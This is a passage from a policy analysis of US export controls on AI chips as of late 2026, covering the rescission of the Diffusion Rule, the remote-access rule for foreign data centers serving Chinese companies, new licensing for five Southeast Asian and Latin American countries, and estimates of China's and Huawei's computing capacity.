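The two policies therefore differed more in how officials set the terms than in the number of chips approved in 2025. Under the Diffusion Rule, the limits and security conditions were public and applied to every company. In the Gulf, the two sides negotiated them privately and could link them to investment in the United States. Humain said it would not build on Chinese technology, but the Arab Gulf States Institute notes that this pledge did not stop Chinese companies from renting Humain's American chips. BIS did not restrict large rentals of that kind until November 2026.

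For the rest of the world, the administration turned to promoting AI exports. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI exports program. Groups of companies can propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers, and the packages the government selects get priority for federal loans and guarantees. This resembles the strategy Oracle had called "flood the zone", except that the companies must still follow the export rules and get any licenses they need.

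BIS never published the promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule. It sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, according to *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News. The new rule was supposed to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and offer a simpler framework for exports. BIS withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

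### How non-enforcement created a doubt about Chinese subsidiaries

While the Diffusion Rule was unenforced but not formally rescinded, exporters became unsure whether the older headquarters test still required them to get licenses to sell AI chips to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) traces how the doubt arose. From November 2023 the test was in section 744.23 of the regulations, which deals with particular uses and users, and it covered all controlled AI chips. The Diffusion Rule moved the part about the most powerful chips, such as the H100, to section 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide license requirement. The part about weaker chips stayed in section 744.23. In May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements.

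Suppose a company in California wanted to sell H100s to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company in early 2026. Section 744.23 no longer covered H100s. Section 742.6 required a license, but only through a worldwide requirement that BIS had said it would not enforce. An exporter could conclude that no license was needed. But selling a weaker chip to the same subsidiary clearly still required one under the old section, which would have made the weaker chip harder to sell than the stronger one.

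The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had probably never intended this. *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025) had concluded in May 2025 that the earlier controls remained in effect. In January 2026 BIS confirmed that it would presume denial of license applications for Chinese-owned buyers in other countries, which makes sense only if those buyers needed a license. Still, the text of the regulations conflicted with BIS's public statements, and billions of dollars in sales depended on which an exporter followed.

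On Sunday, May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement, in what *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) calls "a rare weekend release". Its policy of non-enforcement excluded buyers that were based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent was. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance covered computers and other products containing the chips.

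The move to section 742.6 had a lasting effect on sellers' liability. The 2023 version applied when the seller had "knowledge" of who the buyer was, a term the regulations define broadly. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* warns that under section 742.6, BIS can penalize a seller on a strict liability basis. A seller can therefore owe a civil penalty even if it did not know that its customer had a Chinese parent.

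BIS said that genuine data center operators who otherwise followed the rules could keep using, storing and servicing chips already in place until further notice. Chinese subsidiaries could therefore keep using any chips that sellers might have supplied without a license during the year of doubt.

### The formal rescission and what survived

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, 18 months after announcing that it would. It did so in a larger rule, mainly about renting chips to Chinese companies. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls that rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had by then resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The scandal may explain the timing but not the decision to rescind, since BIS had already tried to rescind the Diffusion Rule in February.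 BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the new rule, which is unusual for a regulation that BIS issues and enforces.

The rescission removed the worldwide license requirement, the control on model weights and several license exceptions, including the one for small orders. License requirements returned to roughly the list of countries that BIS had used since 2023, with five additions. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule.

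One is the exception for private companies that make or store AI chips and servers. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) excludes firms that any non-US government owns or controls. The exception became more useful in November 2026, because BIS began requiring licenses for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where companies assemble many servers. Without it, a factory in Penang could have needed a license for each delivery of chips, even if the finished servers were going to a customer in Texas.

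BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. Under the narrower version before 2025, a chip made in Taiwan and shipped straight to a Malaysian company might have been outside US jurisdiction. In that case, a license requirement for Malaysia would not have covered it. The rule now covers shipments to any destination, so if BIS adds a country to the license list, the requirement immediately applies to chips that TSMC makes for buyers there.

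## Renting chips abroad: the remote-access rule of November 2026

Export law governs the movement of things, but a rented chip stays where it is. When a company in Shanghai rents H100s in Malaysia, it sends its training text and code to the data center, the chips there train the model, and the company downloads it. Even a model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Some customers carry the data in person. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding their training data.

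Renting a chip is about as good as owning it for training a model, but it is less secure for the customer. The operator can learn who the customer is and cut off access, and the chips remain outside China if relations break down. Renting is therefore less worrying than smuggling if the main fear is that China will build up a large stock of chips, but both are a concern if the main fear is the next Chinese model.

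### Why renting was outside the export rules

The EAR cover goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a chip normally receives none of these from the chip's owner. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS also considered that no export occurred when a foreign customer used a program on an American server, as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

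The same reasoning works well for most services. An airline that flies a Chinese engineer on a Boeing jet does not export the jet to China. Renting AI chips is different because the customer comes away with a model it can copy and use for years.

After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the headquarters test in 2023, a Chinese company needed a license to own H100s in Malaysia but could rent them from a Malaysian owner without one. BIS calls the 2026 control "a logical extension of existing controls" because it narrows this gap.

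### Earlier attempts to reach rented chips

In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks, and to make sure their foreign resellers ran similar checks. BIS based the proposal on the president's emergency economic powers instead of export law, so it could cover renting even though renting is a service.

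The proposal would mainly have given the government information, and it did not cover a Malaysian company renting out its own chips. BIS had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders it was based on.

The Diffusion Rule dealt with renting mostly through promises. Hogan Lovells notes that the certificate buyers in allied countries had to sign covered some cloud access. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), BIS also told cloud companies in the United States to be wary when an American subsidiary of a foreign company trained an advanced model and wanted the weights. That warning no longer served a purpose once BIS removed the control on weights.

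On the day BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it also issued a policy statement about foreign cloud companies. BIS warned that a seller might need a license if it knew such a company would use the chips to train AI models for Chinese military-intelligence users or for work on weapons of mass destruction. This applied existing end-use controls to renting but did not affect ordinary commercial customers.

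Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities Commerce can control under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House passed a version in September 2024 that expired with that Congress, and passed another in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate has not passed it. On December 4, 2026, Nanos and colleagues listed it among legislation still pending, and it is not one of the three chip measures in the annual defense bill.

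### A license that depends on the data center's customers

BIS acted without waiting for the Senate, and its rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Under the rule, whether moving a chip or changing its use requires a license depends on whom the data center will serve. BIS still does not require a license for renting a chip as such, so the rule is narrower than AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) suggests in describing it as treating remote access as an export.

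Under the new section 744.24 of the regulations, a seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that gives companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these countries, so a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba counts as a Chinese customer. It applies to data centers in allied countries as well as in Southeast Asia. BIS calls AI chips "Super Intelligence" chips because a 2026 executive order replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence".

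"Knowledge" again includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS expects sellers, data centers and foreign foundries to investigate their customers, including whether they have indirect Chinese owners. The rule covers indirect access, so a data center cannot avoid it by renting to a Japanese reseller that passes the computing power on to a Chinese company.

A server maker also cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign server or any other foreign product. Morrison Foerster explains that the usual allowance for foreign-made goods with little US content does not apply here.

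Unusually, the rule also covers chips that are already abroad. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 4,000 H100s in 2025 for local customers and now rents 700 of them to a Chinese company. Their combined TPP is 700 × 15,832, or about 11.1 million, so the Malaysian company needs no license. If the customer asks for 100 more, the total rises to about 12.7 million, and the Malaysian company must get a license before providing them, even though no chip has moved and it may never have dealt with an American exporter.

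BIS can require this because the EAR treat a change of use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer. Whoever makes the change, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, is responsible for the license.

BIS reviews these applications case by case. If the Chinese company wanted to buy the same 800 H100s and put them in Malaysia itself, BIS would presume that it should deny the license. The rule therefore still treats renting more leniently than owning, though the difference is smaller than before. Approving some rentals makes sense if officials think the risk is lower when an operator can monitor a customer and cut it off.

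Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Under the rule, those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". A separate provision lets qualifying shipments already on their way on November 19 arrive under the old rules until December 21.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems will be hard to police. A Chinese social media company could rent 5,000 H100s to choose videos for its users and run the same chips at night to train a language model. The electricity bill would look much the same, though the cloud company might notice a difference in how the chips exchange data or in the software they run. To do so, it would have to monitor its customer closely, and many customers choose a cloud company partly because it promises not to monitor them.

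### What 12 million TPP can do

The threshold is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's TPP. For the H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A data center can therefore provide at most 757 H100s without a license. These would fill 95 servers and draw about one megawatt, a small part of a modern data center. For Nvidia's B200, whose TPP is about 36,000, the limit is 333, and it will keep falling as chips get faster.

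At 40 percent of peak speed, they would need more than 10 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training at which the Diffusion Rule began to control a model's weights. So the threshold is low enough to stop a company from training one of the largest models in a single unlicensed rental.

The rule still leaves room for serious work. DeepSeek reported that the main training of V3, one of the best open models when released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million H800-hours. The same training would take about five months on 758 chips of that speed. 758 H100s could also run about 3,300 agents, each processing 10 million tokens a day with a model of 100 billion weights, if the chips ran at a tenth of peak speed.

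TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how fast a customer can compute, not how much it computes in total. A company can rent 700 H100s for a year, which is 8,400 chip-months of work, without a license, but if it rents 7,000 for one month, its supplier needs a license even though less work gets done. A limit on speed suits a rule aimed at large training runs, which developers want to finish in months, but it does less to restrict steady uses such as answering customers' questions.

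### Splitting a large rental into small ones

BIS adds up the chips at "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites with a network connection that lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s at each of 20 data centers would be below the threshold at each site. But if one operator owned all 20 sites and ran them as a single cloud, the 14,000 chips would be counted together, for a total of about 222 million TPP, more than 18 times the threshold.

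The harder case is a customer that rents from 20 unrelated operators and connects the sites itself. Each operator may see only its own 700 chips. Training one large model this way is inefficient because the chips must constantly exchange results over slow long-distance connections. Running a finished model is much easier to divide. The customer can put a copy at each site and send each user to whichever site is free, so the sites hardly need to communicate.

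Whether those sites count as linked may depend on who links them. If linking them through the customer's own software counts, operators would need to know what their competitors are renting to the same customer. Otherwise, a company can run models on a large amount of computing power rented in small pieces.

It is also unclear whether computing power rented to different customers in one data center should be added together. BIS refers in some passages to access by "an entity" and in others to access by "companies". If a data center rents 400 H100s each to two unrelated Chinese companies, neither exceeds the threshold, but together they do. The words "aggregate TPP" suggest adding them up, and a cautious operator would do so. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the way BIS adds up computing power as key points for companies to raise in their comments, which are due by January 19,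 2027.

Data centers in the United States appear to be outside the rule. A chip that goes from a factory in Texas to a data center in Virginia is not exported, and a change of customer there is not a transfer within a foreign country. BIS also wrote that its concern was computing power in foreign data centers. This gap matters less than the one in Southeast Asia did, since American authorities can investigate a company in Virginia directly. The 2024 proposal on customer identification would have addressed the gap, and the Remote Access Security Act could close it.

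### Licenses for five more countries

BIS also began requiring a license to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the final customers are. It said these countries had a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

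The license requirement does not apply to chips for companies that are based in the United States or have an American ultimate parent. This exclusion depends on monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), which the exporter or other supplier must file, according to Morrison Foerster. Microsoft can therefore receive chips at a data center in Johor without a license, while a Japanese or Malaysian competitor there needs one. The exclusion does not cover the remote-access control, so an American cloud company still needs a license if it will provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

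The exclusion follows from BIS's view that diversion is the main risk, because American authorities have more power over a company headquartered in the United States. But smugglers have allegedly used American companies before, as in the Florida and Texas cases. A front company with an American parent on paper could try the same in Singapore, and officials would depend on the monthly reports to notice.

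The public evidence for the choice of countries is stronger for some than for others. Several of the largest smuggling cases involve Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, and trade data suggest that many AI servers reached China from Indonesia. The case for Brazil is less obvious. TikTok's plans for a large data center in the northeastern state of Ceará may have drawn attention to the country, but having a large Chinese customer is not evidence of smuggling.

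The objection that smugglers will move to other countries applies to this list too, and a license requirement also affects every honest buyer in a listed country. BIS replies in part that governments can influence what happens on their territory. It threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system, and threatened companies with the Entity List. These threats give governments outside the five countries a reason to act before smugglers arrive.

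### Changed presumptions for foundries

A Chinese company can also get computing power by having a foreign foundry make chips the company designed, as Huawei allegedly did through Sophgo. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this by requiring foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise.

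The November rule removes some of the ways to overcome this presumption for designers that BIS has not approved or authorized, if they or their ultimate parents are based in countries to which AI chip exports require a license. These countries now include Singapore and Malaysia. If a new company in Singapore orders a networking chip from TSMC, the foundry may have fewer ways than before to show that the chip does not need a license, even if the chip has nothing to do with AI.

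BIS said it wanted oversight of companies that use factories in third countries. It had some reason to look at Singapore, because in January 2025 TSMC reportedly stopped supplying PowerAIR, a chip designer based there, over possible links to Huawei. But honest young companies, which have no record with BIS and few lawyers, face the most paperwork as a result.

### How the rule differs from the Diffusion Rule

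The same document that rescinded the Diffusion Rule brought back part of its purpose by a different method.

| | Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The most powerful chips going to any country, with many exceptions | Chips going to countries of concern and five more countries, and to data centers anywhere that serve Chinese companies above the threshold |
| Main trigger | Where the chips are and who owns them | Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them remotely |
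| Caps | 790 million TPP for each middle-group country through 2027, with separate limits for approved companies | No country caps |
| Allies | Companies from 18 allies and partners could buy freely in those places | Most allied companies can buy freely at home but need licenses in the five countries |
| American companies | Limits on the share of computing power they could put abroad under universal approval | No license in the five countries if the supplier reports |

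Poland and India gain most from the change. The Diffusion Rule gave each a cap, and now neither needs a license for ordinary purchases. Malaysia now has no cap, but its small buyers are worse off. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Malaysian university could have bought up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Now it generally needs a license even for a single server.

The Diffusion Rule barely covered remote users, so under it a German data center could have rented 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company to run models or train a modest one. Since November 2026, the data center has needed a license for such a rental unless the work is for a recommender system. But it can rent any number of chips to a Brazilian or Saudi company to train a model. The Diffusion Rule's certificate would have restricted such rentals for training the most advanced models.

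BIS has stopped trying to decide where the world's largest clusters should be. The new rule is closer to the older goal of keeping computing power from China, for which the remote user's identity matters more than the size of a friendly country's data centers. It does much less to prevent the theft of model weights, because it sets no general security standards for data centers.

### Legal authority and past rentals

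A company challenging the rule could point to the Remote Access Security Act. If Congress has to pass a law before Commerce can control remote access, Commerce presumably lacks that power today. BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions support this conclusion.

BIS can answer that it is controlling chips, not services. The Export Control Reform Act covers in-country transfers, which it defines as changes in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. BIS has long required licenses for otherwise uncontrolled goods bound for a missile program, and a license requirement based on how a data center will use a chip is the same kind of control.

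This answer is strongest when a seller ships new chips and knows about the Chinese customer, and weaker when a Malaysian company has owned the chips for years. The company could argue that it rented out computing power before and still does, so only its customers have changed. BIS would have to show that serving a different customer is a different use.

Getting a court to decide would be difficult. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce relied on the 2018 act to issue the rule without first taking public comments. The act also exempts BIS's export control decisions from most of the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal rules. The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of the legal doubt, which is one reason for Congress to pass it even though the rule already exists.

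A more immediate question for companies is whether what they did before November was legal. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. The question matters because the government can seek civil penalties for up to five years after a violation.

Parekh (2026) argues in *AI*, a newsletter post about Nvidia after Huang's resignation, that the route through Malaysian data centers was legal by design and that Washington had largely chosen it. The two advisory opinions are good evidence for this. The 90-day deadline is too, because BIS would not usually invite companies to apply for permission to continue something it had always considered illegal.

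However, the opinions do not protect everyone. They concerned renting computing power, not the original sale of the chips. If a data center operator hid a Chinese parent company, or a seller knew that the customer was working on weapons, an older license requirement could have applied. Megaspeed's case may depend on such facts. An operator that has ordinary commercial customers and reported its ownership accurately has a much better defense.

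### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credited the rule to Treasury and the National Security Council in its press release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

Earlier reports suggest the work was not entirely new. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* described preparations in August 2026. Shortly before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people who said Commerce was completing it. Those reports fit the press release if Treasury and the council took over or rewrote a draft, but they leave unclear who did which part of the work.

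Who wrote the rule probably does not affect its validity, because Commerce issued it under its own authority and other departments routinely help write export rules. It matters more for how the rule will work, since BIS has to answer exporters' questions, judge applications and impose penalties. If BIS staff did not choose the 12 million threshold or define linked data centers, they may find it harder to explain the intent behind those provisions. An agency that did not want a rule may also enforce it less eagerly, though nothing in the release shows that BIS opposed this one.

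### Reactions in Southeast Asia

Singapore responded within a day. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Two ministries then said in a joint statement that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

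Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, was at a conference in San Francisco that week. Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reports that she asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. Stan (2026), in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*, adds that her government was already talking to US officials and continuing its own investigation of Megaspeed.

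Malaysia has more to lose. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, and that analysts warned closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth. The government still said that data centers there must comply with the US rules. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could "snuff out" the region's data center boom.

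Neither government publicly attacked the rule the way the European Commission and Poland had attacked the Diffusion Rule. They had reason to be careful, since BIS had just threatened countries that tolerate evasion, and both governments need licenses for their companies. "Trusted access" sounds like a request for terms similar to what American companies already have.

### The first effects on cloud contracts

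By early December, the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, that would rent about 240,000 H100s for three years.

The figure is early and combines two outcomes. A delayed contract may go ahead once BIS grants a license, and BIS had had less than three weeks to consider any applications. Some companies may also have pulled back because of the scandal around Huang and the smuggling investigations. Nanos and colleagues observe that suppliers and investors have become reluctant to take on anything related to China, which could stop a data center project even where the rule allows it.

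SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to do more of their training at home and run the finished models overseas. The threshold encourages this because a large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips in one place, which an operator abroad can no longer provide without a license. A company can serve users in Jakarta or São Paulo with a few hundred chips near each city.

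## What the controls have done to China's AI and to the United States

The controls could leave China with less computing power, weaken or delay its AI models, or limit what its armed forces can do. Some of these effects are much easier for outsiders to check than others.

Computing power is the easiest to estimate, because chips leave traces in sales figures, customs records and satellite photographs, although smugglers hide part of the total. Outsiders can test a model only if its developer has released it, which excludes any that a company or an army keeps private. BIS justified the 2022 rule mainly by military uses, but military effects are the hardest for the public to verify, because almost nothing is visible from outside. Procurement records show that Chinese research institutes with defense ties have bought restricted chips, but not what they did with them, and an improvement in a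 radar may come more from its antenna than from any AI chip.

Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls, so even good measurements cannot establish what they caused. Comparing China before and after the first rule, in October 2022, does not isolate the effect of the controls, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months later and American companies then began spending far more on chips. China's share of the world's AI computing power would probably have fallen even without the controls.

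Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of what China's share of new computing power would have been without the controls. In November 2023 the company told investors that China and the other affected destinations had been bringing in 20 to 25 percent of its data center revenue. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that China's share of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 is about 10 percent, including chips made in China. The controls more than halved Chinese companies' share if those companies would otherwise have kept pace with the rest of the world, but the effect was smaller if they would have fallen behind anyway for lack of money.

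### How much computing power China has

The same estimate gives the United States 72 percent, about seven times China's share. The gap looks wider when computing power is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that this share had been falling. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or roughly a quarter of the world total. These figures imply a world total equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which Chinese companies owned about 1 million. Chinese companies' stock was still growing, but more slowly than everyone else's.

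The 5 percent leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Adding Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents raises China's total to about 1.7 million, or 8 percent. Rented chips may add even more. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's computing power from foreign clouds at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If so, Chinese companies now rent about as much computing power abroad as they legally owned at home a year ago. The 2027 forecast appeared a few weeks before BIS restricted large rentals, so it is a fair guide to how much computing power China could lose under that rule.

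Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi counted more than 1,000 Chinese data centers for SemiAnalysis and, in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), put their capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. The United States therefore has a little over twice China's data center capacity, but about seven times its AI computing power. Both capacity figures include ordinary data centers, but the gap suggests that chips hold China back more than buildings or electricity do.

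### The Horinger data center

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the shortage at a single site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing power for Epoch AI from satellite images and public sources. AI servers produce far more heat than ordinary ones, so the researchers counted the cooling units on each roof, estimated how much heat they could remove, and from that worked out how much power the computers inside could use. They left out one zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for AI chips. In some images, colored blurs on the fans showed that they were turning and that the buildings were therefore in use.

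Satellite images don't show which chips are inside the buildings, so Cottier and Bye assumed a mix based on what Huawei had been selling about four months before each one opened. They estimated that the site held roughly 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Counting each 910C as 0.76 of an H100, this gave the site the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range from 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

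The percentage has already fallen. By November 27, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which puts Horinger at about 5.5 percent of its capacity. Even the top of Horinger's range would be less than a tenth. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Horinger is probably not China's largest site, though. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, that has 123,000 H100-equivalents and could grow to 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027.

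Horinger's computers draw about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A server full of B200s needs about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. China can partly make up for inefficient chips with cheap and plentiful electricity, but only if it can make enough chips.

A site of this size is still large enough for serious training. At 40 percent of peak speed, 81,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. Huawei's chips would probably take longer because their software uses the hardware less efficiently. China can therefore complete a large training run despite the shortage, but the shortage limits how many runs its developers can attempt, how many experiments they can do beforehand and how many users they can serve afterwards.

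### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, four times the maximum that Jeffrey Kessler of BIS had given Congress. Foreign parts may explain much of the difference. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Kessler's figure may have been closer to what China could make on its own than to what Huawei could assemble with stockpiled parts.

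For 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million chips, which it divides by the source of their memory:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese firms can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled by 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

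A third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and only about a sixth use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Together, all the chips have the arithmetic speed of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output for the year, which is equivalent to about 23 million H100s. The million or so H200s that Washington has approved for China would exceed Huawei's whole 2026 output in total arithmetic speed, since an H200 is as fast as an H100 by that measure.

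Some supporters of the controls overstate Huawei's weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. By Epoch AI's figures for 2026, a thirteenfold increase would be enough, though that is still far more than Huawei has planned.

### The memory and equipment controls of December 2024

Since December 2024, suppliers have needed a license to send high-bandwidth memory to China separately from a processor. The rule covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A typical stack of the kind used in the 910C delivers about 460 gigabytes per second from 110 square millimeters, or 4.2 per square millimeter, more than twice the limit. Most of this memory comes from South Korea, and BIS applied the license requirement to it through the foreign direct product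 rule.

The same document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), also restricted more of the equipment used to make advanced chips. The two controls support each other. Huawei could pair Korean memory with Chinese processors if the memory control didn't exist, and the equipment control slows Chinese firms' efforts to replace the missing memory with their own.

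By the time the memory control took effect, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks, according to Epoch AI, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. The control therefore barely slowed their chip production through 2025. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Older restrictions on lithography machines limit the processors themselves. SMIC, the foundry that makes most of Huawei's dies, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it prints each layer in several passes with older ones. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. Repeated passes also cause more defects, which hurt large dies the most. If defects fall at random, then:

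Share of dies without a defect = e^(−defects per square centimeter × area in square centimeters)

Huawei's 910C uses two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and its Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. At an illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per square centimeter, 26 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with 45 percent of the smaller ones. Huawei probably accepted less silicon in each chip to get more working chips. As a result, the 950 has only about half the H100's 8-bit speed, four years after the H100 came out.

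SemiAnalysis considers memory a tighter limit than SMIC's factories. It estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei needed at most 20,000 to make millions of dies.

The memory shortage should ease as CXMT, China's largest memory maker, expands. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. Nvidia can therefore produce almost 200 times as much computing power as Huawei can with Chinese memory. In 2028 Nvidia would have 11 times as much memory and get 9 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, for a gap of about 100 to 1. China would thus catch up considerably in memory but fall further behind in processors. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic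 supply of memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

These forecasts assume that China will not make its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. They also measure output by arithmetic speed, but memory bandwidth matters more for answering users. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output would rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028.

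### What Chinese developers do with Huawei's chips

DeepSeek has had more success running models on Huawei's Ascend chips than training them. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. In September, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to serve users and had no plans to train on them. In December, TechNode reported DeepSeek's statement that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

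The 950DT's design explains much of this. It reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100, but calculates only half as fast, so it is better suited to generating answers than to training. Running a finished model is also easier than training one, because a fault spoils some answers rather than weeks of work by thousands of connected chips.

DeepSeek's order would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so other Chinese companies may have trouble getting any. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had also put off exporting its AI chips because of the shortage. This weakens, at least for now, the warning that buyers who were denied American chips would turn to Huawei.

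The best evidence that training on Chinese chips is becoming possible comes from Meituan, a food delivery company, which says it trained a model with a trillion weights on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. China AI Dispatch concludes that a company few people think of as an AI developer no longer needs imports to do what the controls were meant to prevent. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the technical plausibility of Meituan's claim as an open question. The cluster would have enough computing power if each chip matched a 910C. It would then equal about 38,000 H100s and could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 76 days at 40 percent of peak speed. It is much less certain that the software could keep 50,000 chips working at that rate.

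### How far behind Chinese models are

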